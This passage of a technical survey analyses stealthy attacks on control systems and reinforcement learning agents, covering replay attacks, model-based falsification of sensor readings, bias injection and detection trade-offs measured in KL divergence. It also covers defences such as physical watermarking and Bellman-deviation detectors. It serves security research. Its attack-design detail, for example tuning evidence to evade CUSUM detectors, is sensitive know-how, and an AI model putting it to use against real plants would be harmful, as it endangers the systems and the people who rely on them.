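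All these results require the attacker to have access to the sensors. An attacker who can alter only the actions cannot subtract the growing offset from the readings, so instability alone doesn't help them hide. Khazraei and Pajic note that an attack through the control input can instead exploit an unstable invariant zero, which allows motion that the sensors don't show.

### Finding attacks on nonlinear systems by simulation

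Patil and colleagues study nonlinear attacks that need no access to the sensors. Their system runs in continuous time and follows

dx = f(x) dt + g(x) u dt + h(x) dv.

In normal operation, v is Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of adding independent Gaussian noise at every step. The attacker adds a bias θ to this noise. In the paper's vehicle examples, the noise acts on the acceleration and steering commands, so the bias in effect alters the executed action. The controller can monitor v directly, which gives it about as much information as seeing the full state and knowing the dynamics.

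The total evidence is the KL divergence ½E∫‖θ‖² dt, where E denotes the average over runs. The attacker maximises

expected cost to the controller − λ × KL divergence,

where λ is the price it puts on each nat of evidence. The best bias pushes the state in the direction in which the attacker's future gain rises fastest. It pushes harder when λ is small and where the system's noise is strong enough to hide the push.

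Computing this direction normally requires solving a nonlinear partial differential equation, which becomes impractical with many state variables. Patil and colleagues use a change of variables that makes the equation linear, so its solution can be written as an average over runs without an attack. The attacker simulates many normal runs from the current state and weights each one by exp(future cost/λ). The weighted average of the first random disturbance in each run gives the bias.

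Suppose that half the simulated runs begin with a unit push to the left and have a total cost of 2, while the other half begin with a unit push to the right and have a total cost of 0. With λ = 1, the weights are 7.39 and 1, and the weighted average is a push of 0.76 to the left. With λ = 10, the average push to the left is only 0.10. In effect, the attacker imitates the random disturbances that would have done the most harm.

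The attacker needs a simulator for this, but not the system's equations. Patil (2025) explains in *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* that the computed policy converges to the optimal one as the number of runs grows, and that graphics processors can simulate many runs in parallel. Patil and colleagues leave to future work how many runs the attack problem needs for a given accuracy. A low λ probably requires more runs, because a few runs with very high cost then dominate the average.

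The best attack here adds a bias that depends only on the time and the state, while Bai and colleagues' best attack adds random noise. The difference comes partly from the sampling rate. Raising the noise's standard deviation by 10% gives a detector about 0.0097 nats of information per sample, which adds up to about 1 nat per second at 100 samples per second and about 3 at 300. In continuous time the number of samples is unlimited, so the detector picks up any change in the noise level immediately. A real controller samples at a finite rate, so an attacker can still gain from adding noise.

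### The controller's countermeasure

Patil and colleagues also let the controller choose its policy to do as well as possible against the attacker's best response. Russo and Proutiere left a max-min problem of this kind open for MDPs. If the controller's cost is quadratic in its actions, the problem becomes one of risk-sensitive control, in which the controller minimises

λ ln E[exp(cost/λ)]

over runs without an attack. This gives rare, expensive outcomes more weight than an ordinary average would. The controller therefore prepares for an attack by avoiding situations in which an unlucky disturbance could do great harm.

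The controller can also compute this policy by simulation, but only if the noise acts in the same directions as the controller's actions and the penalty on actions is small in the directions where the noise is strong. With one action u that acts on the state with unit strength, noise of variance σ² and a penalty of ½Ru² on the action, these restrictive conditions reduce to Rσ² < λ. If the attacker cares too little about detection, λ is too small and the method fails.

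Both sides also have to know λ. A real controller would have to guess λ, and if it guessed too high, it would prepare for a weaker attack than the one it faces.

Patil and colleagues warn that KL divergence may not be the right measure of stealth over a finite period, and leave finding a better one to future work. Their asymptotic formula for the error exponent has a correction proportional to the square root of the attack's length. In the Gaussian example with false alarms held at 5%, this correction is larger than the main term for attacks shorter than about 270 readings.

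The formula also uses the wrong direction of KL divergence. It gives D(attack ‖ normal) as the exponent for missed detections at a fixed false alarm rate, but the Chernoff-Stein lemma gives D(normal ‖ attack). The two are equal for a constant bias, but can differ if the bias depends on the state, because an attacked system visits different states. This error does not affect the finite-horizon bounds.

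### Total evidence when the state is partly hidden

*Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* also measures evidence over a fixed period, but its controller sees only noisy measurements. The attacker can disturb the state, falsify the measurements, or do both. The paper defines stealth through the expected log-likelihood ratio of the innovations over the whole period, which for a single sensor with noise variance σ² is

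½ E ∫ (HΔ + τ)²/σ² dt.

Here H describes how the sensor reads the state, and τ is the amount by which the attacker falsifies the reading. If the attacker alters only the actions, τ is zero. Δ is the difference between the state estimate from a filter that accounts for the attack and the estimate from the controller's own filter.

This measure can register attacks that the commonly used chi-squared detector misses. That detector checks whether the squared innovations are unusually large. As its sampling interval shrinks, its result comes to depend only on the noise variance. A bias in the innovations doesn't change that variance, but a likelihood test responds to the bias.

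For attacks planned in advance, the paper concludes that disturbing the state can leave no trace, whereas falsifying only the measurements always leaves one, so it calls state attacks "intrinsically more stealthy". But a state attack leaves no trace only if it moves the state in ways the sensors don't show, which is impossible in a system with one state variable that the sensor reads. The trace of a measurement attack can also be too small to matter. In the one-state example, Khazraei and Pajic's attack, which alters only the measurements, moves the real state by 91 and reveals at most 0.00005 nats.

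The state attacks in this model are also usually more powerful than altered actions, because the attacker can change every state variable directly. An intruder on the control channel can push the state only in directions the actuators affect.

An adaptive attacker can adjust its disturbance of the state as measurements come in, but it sees only the falsified measurements. The paper therefore requires the attacker to choose the falsification in advance. Otherwise each falsified reading would change the information the attacker uses for its next choice, and the standard method of separating estimation from control would fail. The paper first finds the best state disturbance for a given falsification and then optimises the falsification.

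In a simulated one-state system, the adaptive attack did more damage than the one planned in advance. The paper proves that its equations for the adaptive attack have a unique solution if the attack is short enough, but leaves open whether they do for longer attacks. For attacks planned in advance, the maximum length the proof covers shrinks as the attacker gives more weight to damage.

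## When the attacker also falsifies the measurements

An attacker who controls both the actions and the sensor readings can drive the system while sending the controller readings that look normal. The attacker can replay recorded readings, or compute false ones from an exact model of the system or from a model learned by eavesdropping.

### Replayed recordings

A replay attack requires the least knowledge. The attacker records the sensor readings while the system runs normally, then takes over the actuators and sends the controller the recording, as the Stuxnet malware did at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Bruno Sinopoli, in the abstract of a talk at CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar*, compares the method to intruders playing back old security video. Sinopoli and Yilin Mo analysed replay attacks on linear systems in 2009. *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, by Liu, Mo and Johansson,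 surveys the work that followed.

One might expect a replay to fail at once, because the controller's commands no longer affect the readings. But the controller computes its commands from the readings. Given the recorded readings, its Kalman filter soon arrives at the recorded estimates, and the controller issues the recorded commands. Each step multiplies the difference between the current and the recorded prediction by

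𝒜 = (A + BL)(I − GC),

where L turns the state estimate into a command and G sets how much of each innovation the filter adds to its current estimate. If 𝒜 is stable, the difference dies out. The innovations then match those in the recording, and Liu and colleagues report that the detection rate falls to the false-alarm rate. If 𝒜 is unstable, the difference grows and the detection rate goes to one. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) concludes that the chi-squared detector is useful against replays only in the unstable case.

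The earlier one-state system has xₖ₊₁ = 0.8xₖ + uₖ + wₖ and yₖ = xₖ + vₖ, with both noises of variance 1. If its controller minimises the average of x² + u², 𝒜 is 0.14, so the difference shrinks by a factor of about seven at each step. After a few steps, no test on the readings and commands can detect the replay, because both look as they do in normal operation.

A replay fails if an operator changes the target, since the recording shows no response to the change. This suggests a defence: have the controller make small, unpredictable changes all the time.

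### A secret random signal

The controller adds a random number Δ, which researchers call a physical watermark, to each command. The defence works as follows:

1. At each step, the controller draws Δ from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance q, and sends u + Δ instead of u.
2. The filter knows the full command, so its prediction of the next reading includes the response to Δ.
3. Without an attack, the system responds to Δ as predicted, and the innovations keep their normal distribution.
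4. During a replay, the readings contain the response to the old random numbers Δ′ from the time of the recording, and no response to the new ones.

The difference between the current and recorded predictions now gains a new term, Δ − Δ′, at every step, so it never decays to zero. In the one-state system, its variance converges to 2q/(1 − 𝒜²), which adds to the normal innovation variance of 2.37.

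The defense worsens control whether or not anyone attacks. In this example, it raises the average cost by 2.37q. With q = 0.07, the cost rises from 1.66 to 1.83, or 10%, while a replay raises the average squared innovation by only 6%.

A detector can do much better than this 6% suggests if it uses the numbers that the controller has just drawn. It then looks for the particular response that is missing rather than for a general increase in size. Liu and colleagues give the KL divergence for such a detector. With one sensor it is

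s − ½ ln(1 + s) nats per reading,

where s is the variance that the response to Δ adds to the prediction, divided by the normal innovation variance. In the example, s is 0.030 and the divergence is 0.015 nats. A detector that saw only the larger variance would get about 0.0009 nats, a seventeenth as much. With false alarms 10,000 steps apart on average, a CUSUM test that used the random numbers would need roughly 260 steps to detect the replay, by the refined delay formulas from the machine example.

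For a weak signal, both the evidence and the extra cost are proportional to q, so each additional 1% of cost adds about 0.0015 nats of evidence per step. This is better for the defender than the square-root law might suggest. Under that law, the evidence an attacker reveals by adding noise is proportional to the square of the noise's variance, because the controller doesn't know the noise. Here the evidence is proportional to q itself, because the controller knows the signal and the attacker doesn't.

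When a system has several actuators, the controller can choose how to distribute the random signal among them. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (2019) makes this choice by optimally trading off control cost against KL divergence, and for simplicity evaluates the detector on one measurement at a time. Liu and colleagues show that if the draws are independent, an optimal signal varies only one combination of the actuators. The controller can also make successive random numbers depend on one another, which concentrates the signal at the frequency that gives the most evidence per unit of control cost. However, stronger dependence makes the signal easier to predict from its past, so the designer has to limit it.

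The random signal fails if the replay ends before enough evidence has built up, or if the response to the signal doesn't reach the sensors. Other schemes encode the sensor readings instead. Each sensor passes its readings through a secret filter, which the controller inverts. Because the filter's parameters change over time, the controller decodes an old recording with the wrong parameters. Unlike the random signal, encoding doesn't reduce control performance, as long as both ends change parameters in step. However, it can't protect readings that the attacker alters before they are encoded, and Liu and colleagues note that changing the parameters doesn't by itself guarantee detection.

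### Readings computed from an exact model

A random signal in the commands gives no protection against an attacker who has an exact linear model. Smith (2011), in *A Decoupled Feedback Structure for Covertly Appropriating Networked Control Systems*, describes an attacker who adds a signal ν to the command, computes how ν will change the readings, and subtracts that change from the real readings. This works because, as with zero-dynamics attacks, a linear system's responses to separate inputs add up. The controller therefore receives exactly the readings an unattacked system would have produced, including the effects of noise, disturbances and any probing signal.

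Keeping the random numbers secret doesn't help against the simplest version of Smith's attack either, because the attacker reads neither the commands nor the measurements. The real system responds to Δ, and the attacker passes this response on. Secrecy does help against an attacker who replaces the readings with a complete simulation, since that attacker has to know Δ to simulate the response. *Detection of Man-in-the-Middle Attacks in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2023) notes that an attacker with a perfect model would be undetectable if it could also see the commands, and cites private random signals as a defence if it can't.

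Smith simulated the attack on two irrigation canals, 2 and 4 km long, with sluice gates as actuators. The attacker lowered the water in one canal by 10 cm while the controller's readings stayed near their targets. When the attack began, one reading deviated by 3 cm for about ten minutes. Smith calls this deviation significantly smaller than the effect of an ordinary flow disturbance, but gives that effect as about 2 cm, which is less than the deviation. The simulation had no sensor noise, so it can't show whether an operator would notice the deviation.

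Smith also suggests that an attacker's imperfect model is good enough if its errors stay within the margins the controller was designed to tolerate. Those margins keep the control loop stable, but they don't guarantee that an attack stays hidden. By Smith's equations, an error in the model shifts the readings by that error multiplied by the attacker's signal. If the model overstates the gates' effect by 5%, lowering the water by 10 cm shifts the reading by 0.5 cm. With independent sensor noise of 2 cm, this is a quarter of a standard deviation. A controller that knows the canal exactly would gain 0.03 nats of evidence per reading. Few operators know a canal that well, and a small leak or extra inflow could cause the same shift.

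The controller can make its system harder for an attacker to model. Rani and Franceschetti mention moving-target defences, which vary the system's behaviour so that the attacker's knowledge goes out of date. Sensor encoding works similarly, because the attacker has to know the secret filter to subtract the right amount.

### Choosing probes for a nonlinear system

In a nonlinear system, the effect of a command can depend on the state, and a controller can use this to test its sensors. Andersson and Dán (2026), in *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks*, consider a controller that keeps two estimates of the state, one computed from all its sensors and the other without a sensor it suspects. The controller chooses the action that maximises the KL divergence between the next innovations that the two estimates predict, within limits that keep the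 system safe under both estimates.

Suppose a unit of force moves the next reading by 1.0 if the suspected sensor has not been tampered with and by 0.9 if it has, and the noise has standard deviation 1. A force of 1 gives 0.005 nats of evidence, while a force of 10 gives 0.5, because the evidence grows with the square of the force. The best probe is therefore usually the strongest push that the safety limits allow. If commands have the same effect in every state, the two predictions shift by the same amount and no probe helps.

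Andersson and Dán's controller probes only when it is unsure about a sensor, which avoids the drawbacks of constant probing. They tested it on a simulated cart that balances a pole, with 50 runs per attack. The pole fell less often than with a version that never probed, especially when the attacker falsified several sensors. Both versions did far better than existing methods, which failed in every run of the longer attacks.

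These results don't apply directly to attacks on the control channel, because Andersson and Dán's attacker can falsify any sensor but can't alter the actions. In the tests, it only added fixed amounts to the readings, whereas an attacker with a good nonlinear model could adjust the false readings to suit the probe. The controller also computes its probes from a known model of the system, which an agent trained by reinforcement learning may not have.

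### Readings from a learned model

Real attackers rarely start with an exact model of the system, but they can estimate one by watching it. Suppose the state follows xₖ₊₁ = 0.8xₖ + wₖ, the controller knows the coefficient 0.8, and the attacker has estimated it from n observed steps. The estimate has a standard error of 0.6/√n. If the attacker uses this estimate to generate false states, each step gives the controller an average of 1/(2n) nats of evidence that the states are false. Each further parameter the attacker has to estimate adds about as much again.

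An attacker who has listened for 1,000 steps thus reveals about half a nat over the first 1,000 steps of the attack, which isn't enough for reliable detection. After 10,000 steps of the attack, the total is about 5 nats. The time an attacker can stay hidden is roughly proportional to the time spent listening.

Rani and Franceschetti cite two 2021 studies of such attackers in linear systems. One derives bounds on the probability that the deception succeeds, and the other on the time needed to detect it. Their own work removes the assumption that the controller has a model.

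### The Bellman deviation

Their agent knows only its learned values. Let Q(s, a) be the true value of action a in state s if the agent acts optimally afterwards, and V(s) the value of the best action in s. These values satisfy the Bellman equation

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], summed over s′.

The agent has only the estimates Q̂ and V̂. At each step, its test compares the value it predicted with the value it then observed:

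Q̂(s, a) − r − γV̂(s′).

The Bellman deviation is the average of this difference over all visits to the same state and action.

Without an attack, random variation in the rewards and next states averages out, and the deviation approaches

[Q̂(s, a) − Q(s, a)] + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)].

If no learned value is off by more than e, the first part is at most e in size and the second is at most γe. The agent's alarm threshold is the sum of these two bounds, (1 + γ)e.

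During an attack, the false states follow the attacker's model P̂ instead of P. The second part then averages over P̂, but its size is still at most γe. A third part appears:

Σ [P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)] [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

Rani and Franceschetti call the smallest absolute value of this term, over all states and actions, the minimum value drift. The errors in the learned values can cancel at most (1 + γ)e of the drift, so the deviation is at least the drift minus (1 + γ)e. It is certain to exceed the threshold in the long run if

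minimum value drift > 2(1 + γ)e.

With γ = 0.9 and a value error of 0.05, the threshold is 0.095 and the drift has to exceed 0.19.

The agent can set its threshold without knowing the exact error, but it needs an upper limit on that error, which Rani and Franceschetti suggest estimating by bootstrap methods. If the estimate is too low, the agent may raise false alarms. Their 2023 version was harder to apply because its threshold also depended on a lower limit for the error in the attacker's model, which an agent could hardly know. They removed this requirement in 2026. *Secure Reinforcement Learning And The Detection of Man-In-The-Middle-Attacks* (Rani, 2023) also derives a condition of the same kind for linear systems.

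### Is the condition necessary?

Rani and Franceschetti's condition is sufficient for detection, but it is necessary only for a guarantee that covers the worst case. Although they call it necessary and sufficient, their proof of necessity only compares the largest deviation possible without an attack to the smallest deviation their bound allows during one. A detector can therefore succeed even when the condition is not met.

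For example, if the agent allows for errors of up to 0.05 in its values but the values are exact, a drift of 0.10, little more than half the required drift, produces a deviation of 0.10 and raises the alarm. In the worst case, Q̂(s, a) is 0.05 too low and the values of all the next states are 0.05 too high, so the errors cancel 0.095 of the drift. A drift of 0.18 then leaves a deviation of only 0.085, and the agent misses the attack at this state and action.

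The condition is also strict because it uses the smallest drift across all states and actions. If the attacker's model is exact for one action in one state, the minimum is zero and the guarantee disappears. A large drift elsewhere can still expose the attack, because the algorithm raises the alarm when the deviation for any sufficiently visited state and action exceeds the threshold. Rani and Franceschetti need the minimum because they allow the agent to follow any policy, including one that visits only the states and actions with the least drift.

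An attacker can evade this detector by preserving average values instead of probabilities. Suppose an action really leads to a state worth 8 or a state worth 2 with equal probability, and the attacker always reports a state worth 5. If the rewards are equal, the drift is zero. A controller that knew the transition probabilities would raise the alarm the first time it saw this state, because the action never leads there in normal operation.

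### Where the rewards come from

Rani and Franceschetti's theorem also assumes that, during the attack, the agent receives the reward that the true reward function assigns to the false next state, plus random noise. This would hold if a trusted program computed the reward from the sensor readings. In their 2023 paper, the average reward was the same during an attack as before. In the 2026 version, it can change with the false next state.

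If the reward came from the real system instead, it would give the agent a signal the attacker hadn't falsified. For instance, damage to a machine might lower the reward while the reported states looked normal. The theorem doesn't cover this case, which would often favour the agent.

An attacker who can also set the rewards is more dangerous, because it can cancel the drift that the false states cause. If the drift is 0.3 for some action, the attacker can add 0.3 to the reward each time. This requires knowing the values of the states, but the attacker can compute them from its learned model and the reward function. The detector therefore needs at least one channel that the attacker doesn't fully control, or values that the attacker can't work out.

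### Learning time and intermittent attacks

Rani and Franceschetti claim that the time the agent needs to learn grows in proportion to the attacker's learning time. An attacker that watches the system for t steps estimates its transitions with errors of order 1/√t, and the drift shrinks at the same rate. The agent has to reduce its value error to match. Reducing that error to e takes a number of samples proportional to 1/e², so the agent needs a number proportional to t.

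The constant can be large. In the paper's formula it contains the factor (1 + γ)²/(1 − γ)³, which is about 9 for γ = 0.4 and 3,610 for γ = 0.9. By this formula, an agent with γ = 0.9, which looks further ahead, needs about 400 times as much experience as one with γ = 0.4 to keep up with the same attacker.

The paper also claims that no detection algorithm can improve on proportional growth. The proof of this lower bound starts from the condition for the paper's own detector and from the number of samples that model-free learning needs, so it doesn't cover all detectors. For instance, a controller whose engineers supplied an exact model doesn't need to learn more when the attacker does.

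The proof of the proportional rate also has a gap, because it treats 1/√t as the actual size of the drift, while the earlier theorem gives this only as an upper limit. An attacker's estimate may by chance be almost exact for some state and action, which makes the minimum drift much smaller. Proportional growth remains plausible for a fixed chance of missing the attack, but the constant depends on that chance.

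For attacks that switch on and off, Rani and Franceschetti multiply the drift by the fraction of time under attack. If the attacker is active a quarter of the time, the required drift in the example rises from 0.19 to 0.76. The formula assumes that the attacker is active for the same fraction of visits to every state and action. An attacker who chooses when to attack could concentrate on rarely visited states, which the agent would have to assess separately.

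An attack that starts late also takes longer to detect, because the agent averages over its whole record. Rani and Franceschetti prove that any finite delay before the attack leaves the long-run guarantee unchanged. But after 10,000 visits without an attack, a drift of 0.38 takes another 3,333 visits to lift the average above 0.095, even if the learned values are exact. Averaging over only recent visits, or restarting the sum as CUSUM does, would speed up detection but increase random variation.

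The 2023 paper has no simulations. In 2026, Rani and Franceschetti simulated a random walk on 11 positions. The agent could step left, step right or stay, and its reward was highest at the centre. Moves went as intended 60% of the time. In single runs, an agent trained on 5,000 steps detected an attacker who had watched for 1,000 steps, and its deviation stayed below the threshold when there was no attack.

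They then varied both learning times and ran 1,000 trials for each combination. The boundary between frequent and rare detection was close to a straight line, as the theory predicts. These trials support the proportional rate in one small system with γ = 0.4, where the constant is favourable. Rani and Franceschetti report how often the agent detected attacks, but not how often it raised false alarms. They leave agents that use neural networks, and systems with continuous states, to future work.

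### Detectors that learn the dynamics

A controller without a model can instead learn one and then use the stronger likelihood-ratio tests. Liu and colleagues describe an algorithm that does this for linear systems using the secret random signal. Because the signal is independent of the noise, the algorithm can find the system's response after τ steps by averaging the product of each reading and the signal from τ steps earlier, then dividing by the signal's variance. It uses these responses to estimate the dynamics and the noise, and it keeps updating both the detector and the best form of the signal.

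The algorithm never completely removes the randomness from any actuator, since it would then stop learning how the system responds to that actuator. It slowly reduces the extra randomness as its estimates improve. Liu and colleagues report a proof that the signal and the detector converge to the ones a controller with full knowledge would use. The proof requires a stable system, some knowledge of its structure, and a learning period without attacks. An attacker already present during learning could cause the controller to learn a false model.

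In a simulation with five state variables, three sensors and two actuators, Liu and colleagues let the algorithm learn for 10,000 steps. The attacker then recorded 100 steps and replayed them. The learned test statistic closely followed the exact one, and both rose well above their normal level during the replay. This single simulated run shows that a controller can learn enough to detect a simple replay by an attacker with no model. It does not show how well the controller would do against an attacker who has also learned.

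In the earlier example with the coefficient 0.8, suppose the controller has estimated the coefficient from m steps and the attacker from n other steps, and the attack lasts long enough for the controller to measure the false coefficient accurately. The typical gap between the controller's estimate and the coefficient it measures is then only 1.4 times as large as it would be without an attack if m = n, and 3.3 times as large if m = 10n. For this simple system, a controller that learns a model also has to learn from more steps than the attacker does to detect the attack reliably.

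## Numerical studies that measure harm and detectability together

Several of the papers described so far also analyse particular attacks, either by simulation or with their own formulas. They all use small, exactly known models, the largest with 36 states or five state variables. The attacker knows the model, and the detection tests assume the correct normal behaviour. The studies therefore show the trade-off between harm and detectability when the theory's assumptions hold, but provide little evidence about a controller whose own model is slightly wrong.

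### An inventory with altered orders

Russo and Proutiere simulate a shop that can hold up to 35 items. In each round, the controller sees the stock and decides how many items to order. The number of items customers then buy follows a Poisson distribution with mean 6. An order costs 3 plus 2 per item, each item in stock at the start of a round costs 2 to hold, and each sale brings in 4. The controller uses the policy with the highest discounted reward for γ = 0.95.

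The attacker changes the size of the order, but it can't safely increase it. If the intended order would fill the shelf to six items, the next stock can't be more than six, so a stock of seven would prove that something was wrong. Russo and Proutiere exclude substitutions that would make the information rate infinite, and then compare three attacks:

- The size-limited attack does as much harm as possible while changing each order by no more than a fixed number of items.
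- The randomised attack comes from the linear program that limits an upper bound on the information rate.
- The penalised attack is deterministic and pays a price β for each nat of evidence.

To make the comparison fair, they choose settings they describe as causing similar losses: a change of at most three items, a limit of 0.21 nats per step, and β = 6.2. The attacks start after the system has settled, and the results are averages over 100 simulations.

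Two detectors monitor the stock and the intended orders. CUSUM is given the transition probabilities under attack, while the generalised likelihood ratio test estimates them. Because the start of the attack is unknown, the test makes these estimates in parallel from the last 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 190 steps. The randomised attack took roughly three times as long to detect as the size-limited one.

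The theory predicts that detection delay is inversely proportional to the information rate. If the size-limited attacker cuts each order from six items to three, it reveals 0.39 nats per step. The linear program keeps the randomised attack to about 0.21 nats or less, so its delay should be at least 1.9 times as long. The observed factor of three agrees with this, but so would any larger factor and any smaller one down to 1.9. The simulation also supports the argument that limiting the size of a change doesn't make it stealthy. Russo and Proutiere don't report delays for different false-alarm rates, so their results don't test whether delay grows with ln(M) as predicted.

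They give the formula 2m·exp(−c) = δ for the CUSUM threshold c, where δ is the permitted probability of a false alarm in m steps. For a 5% chance in 1,000 steps, c is 10.6. They give no such formula for the other detector. It needs a higher threshold because fitting the attack to the data raises its statistic even when there is no attack, by about half a nat for each freely estimated probability.

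### Why the penalised attack jumps

Russo and Proutiere found that the penalised attack had an information rate of about 0.56 nats when β was below roughly 12, and zero when β was higher. They don't explain the jump, but it follows from the attack being deterministic. A finite system has only finitely many deterministic rules for altering orders, so as β rises, one rule remains the best over a range of values and then another replaces it.

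A calculation from the study's parameters shows how this can happen. When the shelf is empty, the best policy orders six items. The attacker can have fewer delivered:

| Items delivered | Expected reward in the round | Evidence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (no attack) | 5.1 | 0 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.52 |
| 1 | −1.0 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.59 |

Delivering a single item does the most harm, because the shop pays 5 for something it sells for 4. The attacker minimises the reward plus β times the evidence. Delivering one item is best when β is below about 11, and leaving the order alone is best above that. Delivering two, three, four or five items is never best, because these smaller cuts don't reduce the evidence enough to justify doing less harm. The information rate therefore drops straight from 0.58 to zero, close to the reported values.

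A randomised attacker has options beyond these rows. If it randomly cuts one order in four to a single item, the expected loss is 1.5 per round and the evidence is 0.025 nats. Delivering four items every time causes a smaller loss, 1.1 per round, but produces nine times as much evidence.

The calculation doesn't reproduce the whole study. It sets the penalty per nat at β, whereas the paper's formula uses 0.05β. It also gives the penalised attack a much larger loss than a three-item cut, although Russo and Proutiere call the two losses similar.

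It is also unclear which reward they simulated. Their main text bases the reward on the intended order, but the list of limitations gives the opposite assumption. The table counts only items that arrive. If the shop instead calculated the reward from the intended order and the actual next stock, it would record every undelivered item as sold, and cutting orders would appear to increase its profit. If the simulated reward depended on deliveries, a controller that checked its accounts could detect the attack sooner than these two detectors, which ignore the reward.

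Below the threshold, lowering β still reduced the reward but did not change the information rate. Russo and Proutiere attribute this to discounting, which gives early rounds more weight in the penalty. A change in β can therefore affect the attacker's early actions without affecting its long-run behaviour.

They also checked how well the discounted measure of evidence approximates the long-run one. The two agreed when the discount factor was close to 1, as their theorem predicts, and the discounted value never exceeded the long-run one. An attacker who limits only the discounted value may therefore reveal somewhat more in the long run than intended.

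### Random attacks on a linear system

Russo and Proutiere's second example is a linear system whose state the controller sees directly. The attacker adds a disturbance to the intended action and minimises

information per step − β × average squared state.

Here β is the weight on damage, whereas in the inventory it was the weight on evidence. An attacker with β = 0.1 accepts up to 0.1 nats of extra evidence per step to raise the average squared state by 1.

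They prove that the best Gaussian attack achieves a lower value of this objective than the best deterministic attack. Both push the state in the same direction by the same amount, but the Gaussian attack also adds noise. As in the earlier bounds for linear systems, weak noise adds damage in proportion to its variance but evidence only in proportion to the variance squared, so adding some noise always lowers the objective. The theorem doesn't give the best attack overall, because optimizing over all distributions leads to an integral equation with no simple solution.

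The solution is easiest to see with one state variable. Suppose that the controller shrinks each deviation to a fraction L of its size at every step, and that the noise has variance 1. The best Gaussian attack then multiplies both L and the noise variance by the same factor,

g = 1/(1 − 2βP), where P = 1 + gL²P.

For L = 0.134, the formulas give these values:

| β | g | Average squared state, deterministic attack | Average squared state, Gaussian attack | Information rate, Gaussian attack (nats) |
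|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.26 | 1.03 | 1.29 | 0.015 |
| 0.25 | 2.08 | 1.08 | 2.26 | 0.20 |
| 0.35 | 4.09 | 1.43 | 5.84 | 1.34 |

The deterministic attack does little harm here because it can only amplify existing deviations, which this controller removes quickly. At β = 0.25, it reveals 0.011 nats and raises the average squared state by 0.07. The Gaussian attack at β = 0.1 reveals slightly more, 0.015 nats, but raises the average squared state by 0.28.

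As β increases, deviations take longer to die out because the attacker reinforces them. They stop shrinking when gL reaches 1, which happens at β = (1 − L)²/2. For any larger β, the objective has no finite minimum, because the attacker values damage so highly that it prefers to destabilise the system, whatever evidence this reveals.

Russo and Proutiere simulate a system with two state variables, in which the controller shrinks deviations to about 0.001 and 0.134 of their size per step. They find that the limit is about 0.373. The one-variable formula with L = 0.134 gives 0.375, so the deviation that shrinks more slowly accounts for almost all of the limit.

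Their simulated attacks begin at step 25 and use β values of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.35. Both the average squared state and the information rate increase with β. The simulation uses the same equations as the theorem, so it illustrates the result but doesn't test it independently. They plot the log-likelihood ratio but don't measure how long a detector takes to raise an alarm.

### How close an attack comes to the bound

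Bai and colleagues evaluate their bound on the prediction error for two systems. The first, with four state variables, two inputs and two outputs, is right-invertible, so their plotted curve shows the exact maximum damage for each ε. The curve comes directly from the formula, so it too only illustrates the theory.

The second example, which is more informative, has five state variables, two inputs and three outputs, so it isn't right-invertible. Bai and colleagues describe the bound as fairly tight compared with their heuristic attack, but they don't give the size of the gap.

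A separate calculation shows that an attack of this form can't reach the bound, however well the attacker tunes the feedback and the noise. The attack feeds independent Gaussian noise through two inputs, so at any one frequency it can disturb the three outputs in at most two independent directions. This limits the added error to 1.03 at ε = 0.1, which is 16% below the bound of 1.23, and to 4.29 at ε = 1, which is 13% below the bound of 4.91. An attack that reacts to the state might do better, so the maximum remains unknown.

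### Vehicles that leave their path

Patil and colleagues test their attack on a simulated unicycle that has to reach a target without entering an unsafe area, and on a simulated car that has to stay on the road until it crosses a finish line. In both examples, the attacker computes its bias from 10,000 simulated runs.

Patil and colleagues show 100 runs for each setting. Without an attack, neither vehicle failed in any run. Under attack, some unicycles entered the unsafe area and some cars left the road, and both happened more often when the attacker's penalty λ on evidence of the attack was lower. This trend is expected from the attacker's objective, so it mainly confirms that the method of computing the bias works.

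The controller's countermeasure prevented the failures in both examples, but it was tested with only one value of λ per vehicle, and the controller knew that value. No failures in 100 runs is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The paper doesn't report how much the more cautious driving reduces performance when there is no attacker.

They conclude that the attacker can do harm and stay hard to detect. But they didn't run a detector on the simulated attacks or report how much information, in nats, those attacks revealed.

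By a rough calculation, if the unicycle travels in a straight line, moving it one unit of distance forwards or backwards by the end of the run takes at least 1.2 nats at the study's noise level. At 1.2 nats, the best detector's false-alarm and miss probabilities would sum to 0.44. One such run would often go unnoticed, but an attacker who repeated it many times would soon be detected.

The paper does give exact formulas for the error probabilities when the attack instead raises the noise's standard deviation by 10%. Over one unit of time, the smallest sum of the two probabilities is about 0.50 if the controller takes 100 samples and 0.24 if it takes 300.

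### Attacks optimised for a combined objective

*Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* combines damage and evidence in a single objective. The attacker minimises the expected log-likelihood ratio minus λ times the controller's cost, plus a penalty on the size of the attacker's disturbance to the state. In this paper, λ weights damage rather than evidence. The controller's cost includes distance from a reference path and control effort, so the study measures damage to the controller's actual task.

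In the paper's numerical experiments, the optimised attacks achieved a better trade-off between damage and stealth than heuristic ones. This result checks the calculations more than it tests the theory, because an attack that minimises an objective should score at least as well on it as any other permitted attack.

The outcome also depends on the penalty for large disturbances. Without it, the problem has no solution, since the attacker could make its disturbance as large as it liked with no direct penalty. The paper justifies the penalty by arguing that manipulating a physical system is harder than falsifying a sensor. How much harder depends on the plant and the intruder, and a different penalty would lead to a different best attack.

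## Simulated attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents

Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to represent the policy, and often the values of actions. Such agents can handle states and actions with many continuous components, which would make the tables and linear programs of the earlier studies far too large. Many of the experiments use simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d has two, Ant has four, and HalfCheetah is a flat two-legged runner. At each step, the policy sends a command to every joint motor, and the agent earns reward mainly for moving forward. Researchers report the return, the total reward over one episode.

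### Training with an attacker in the loop

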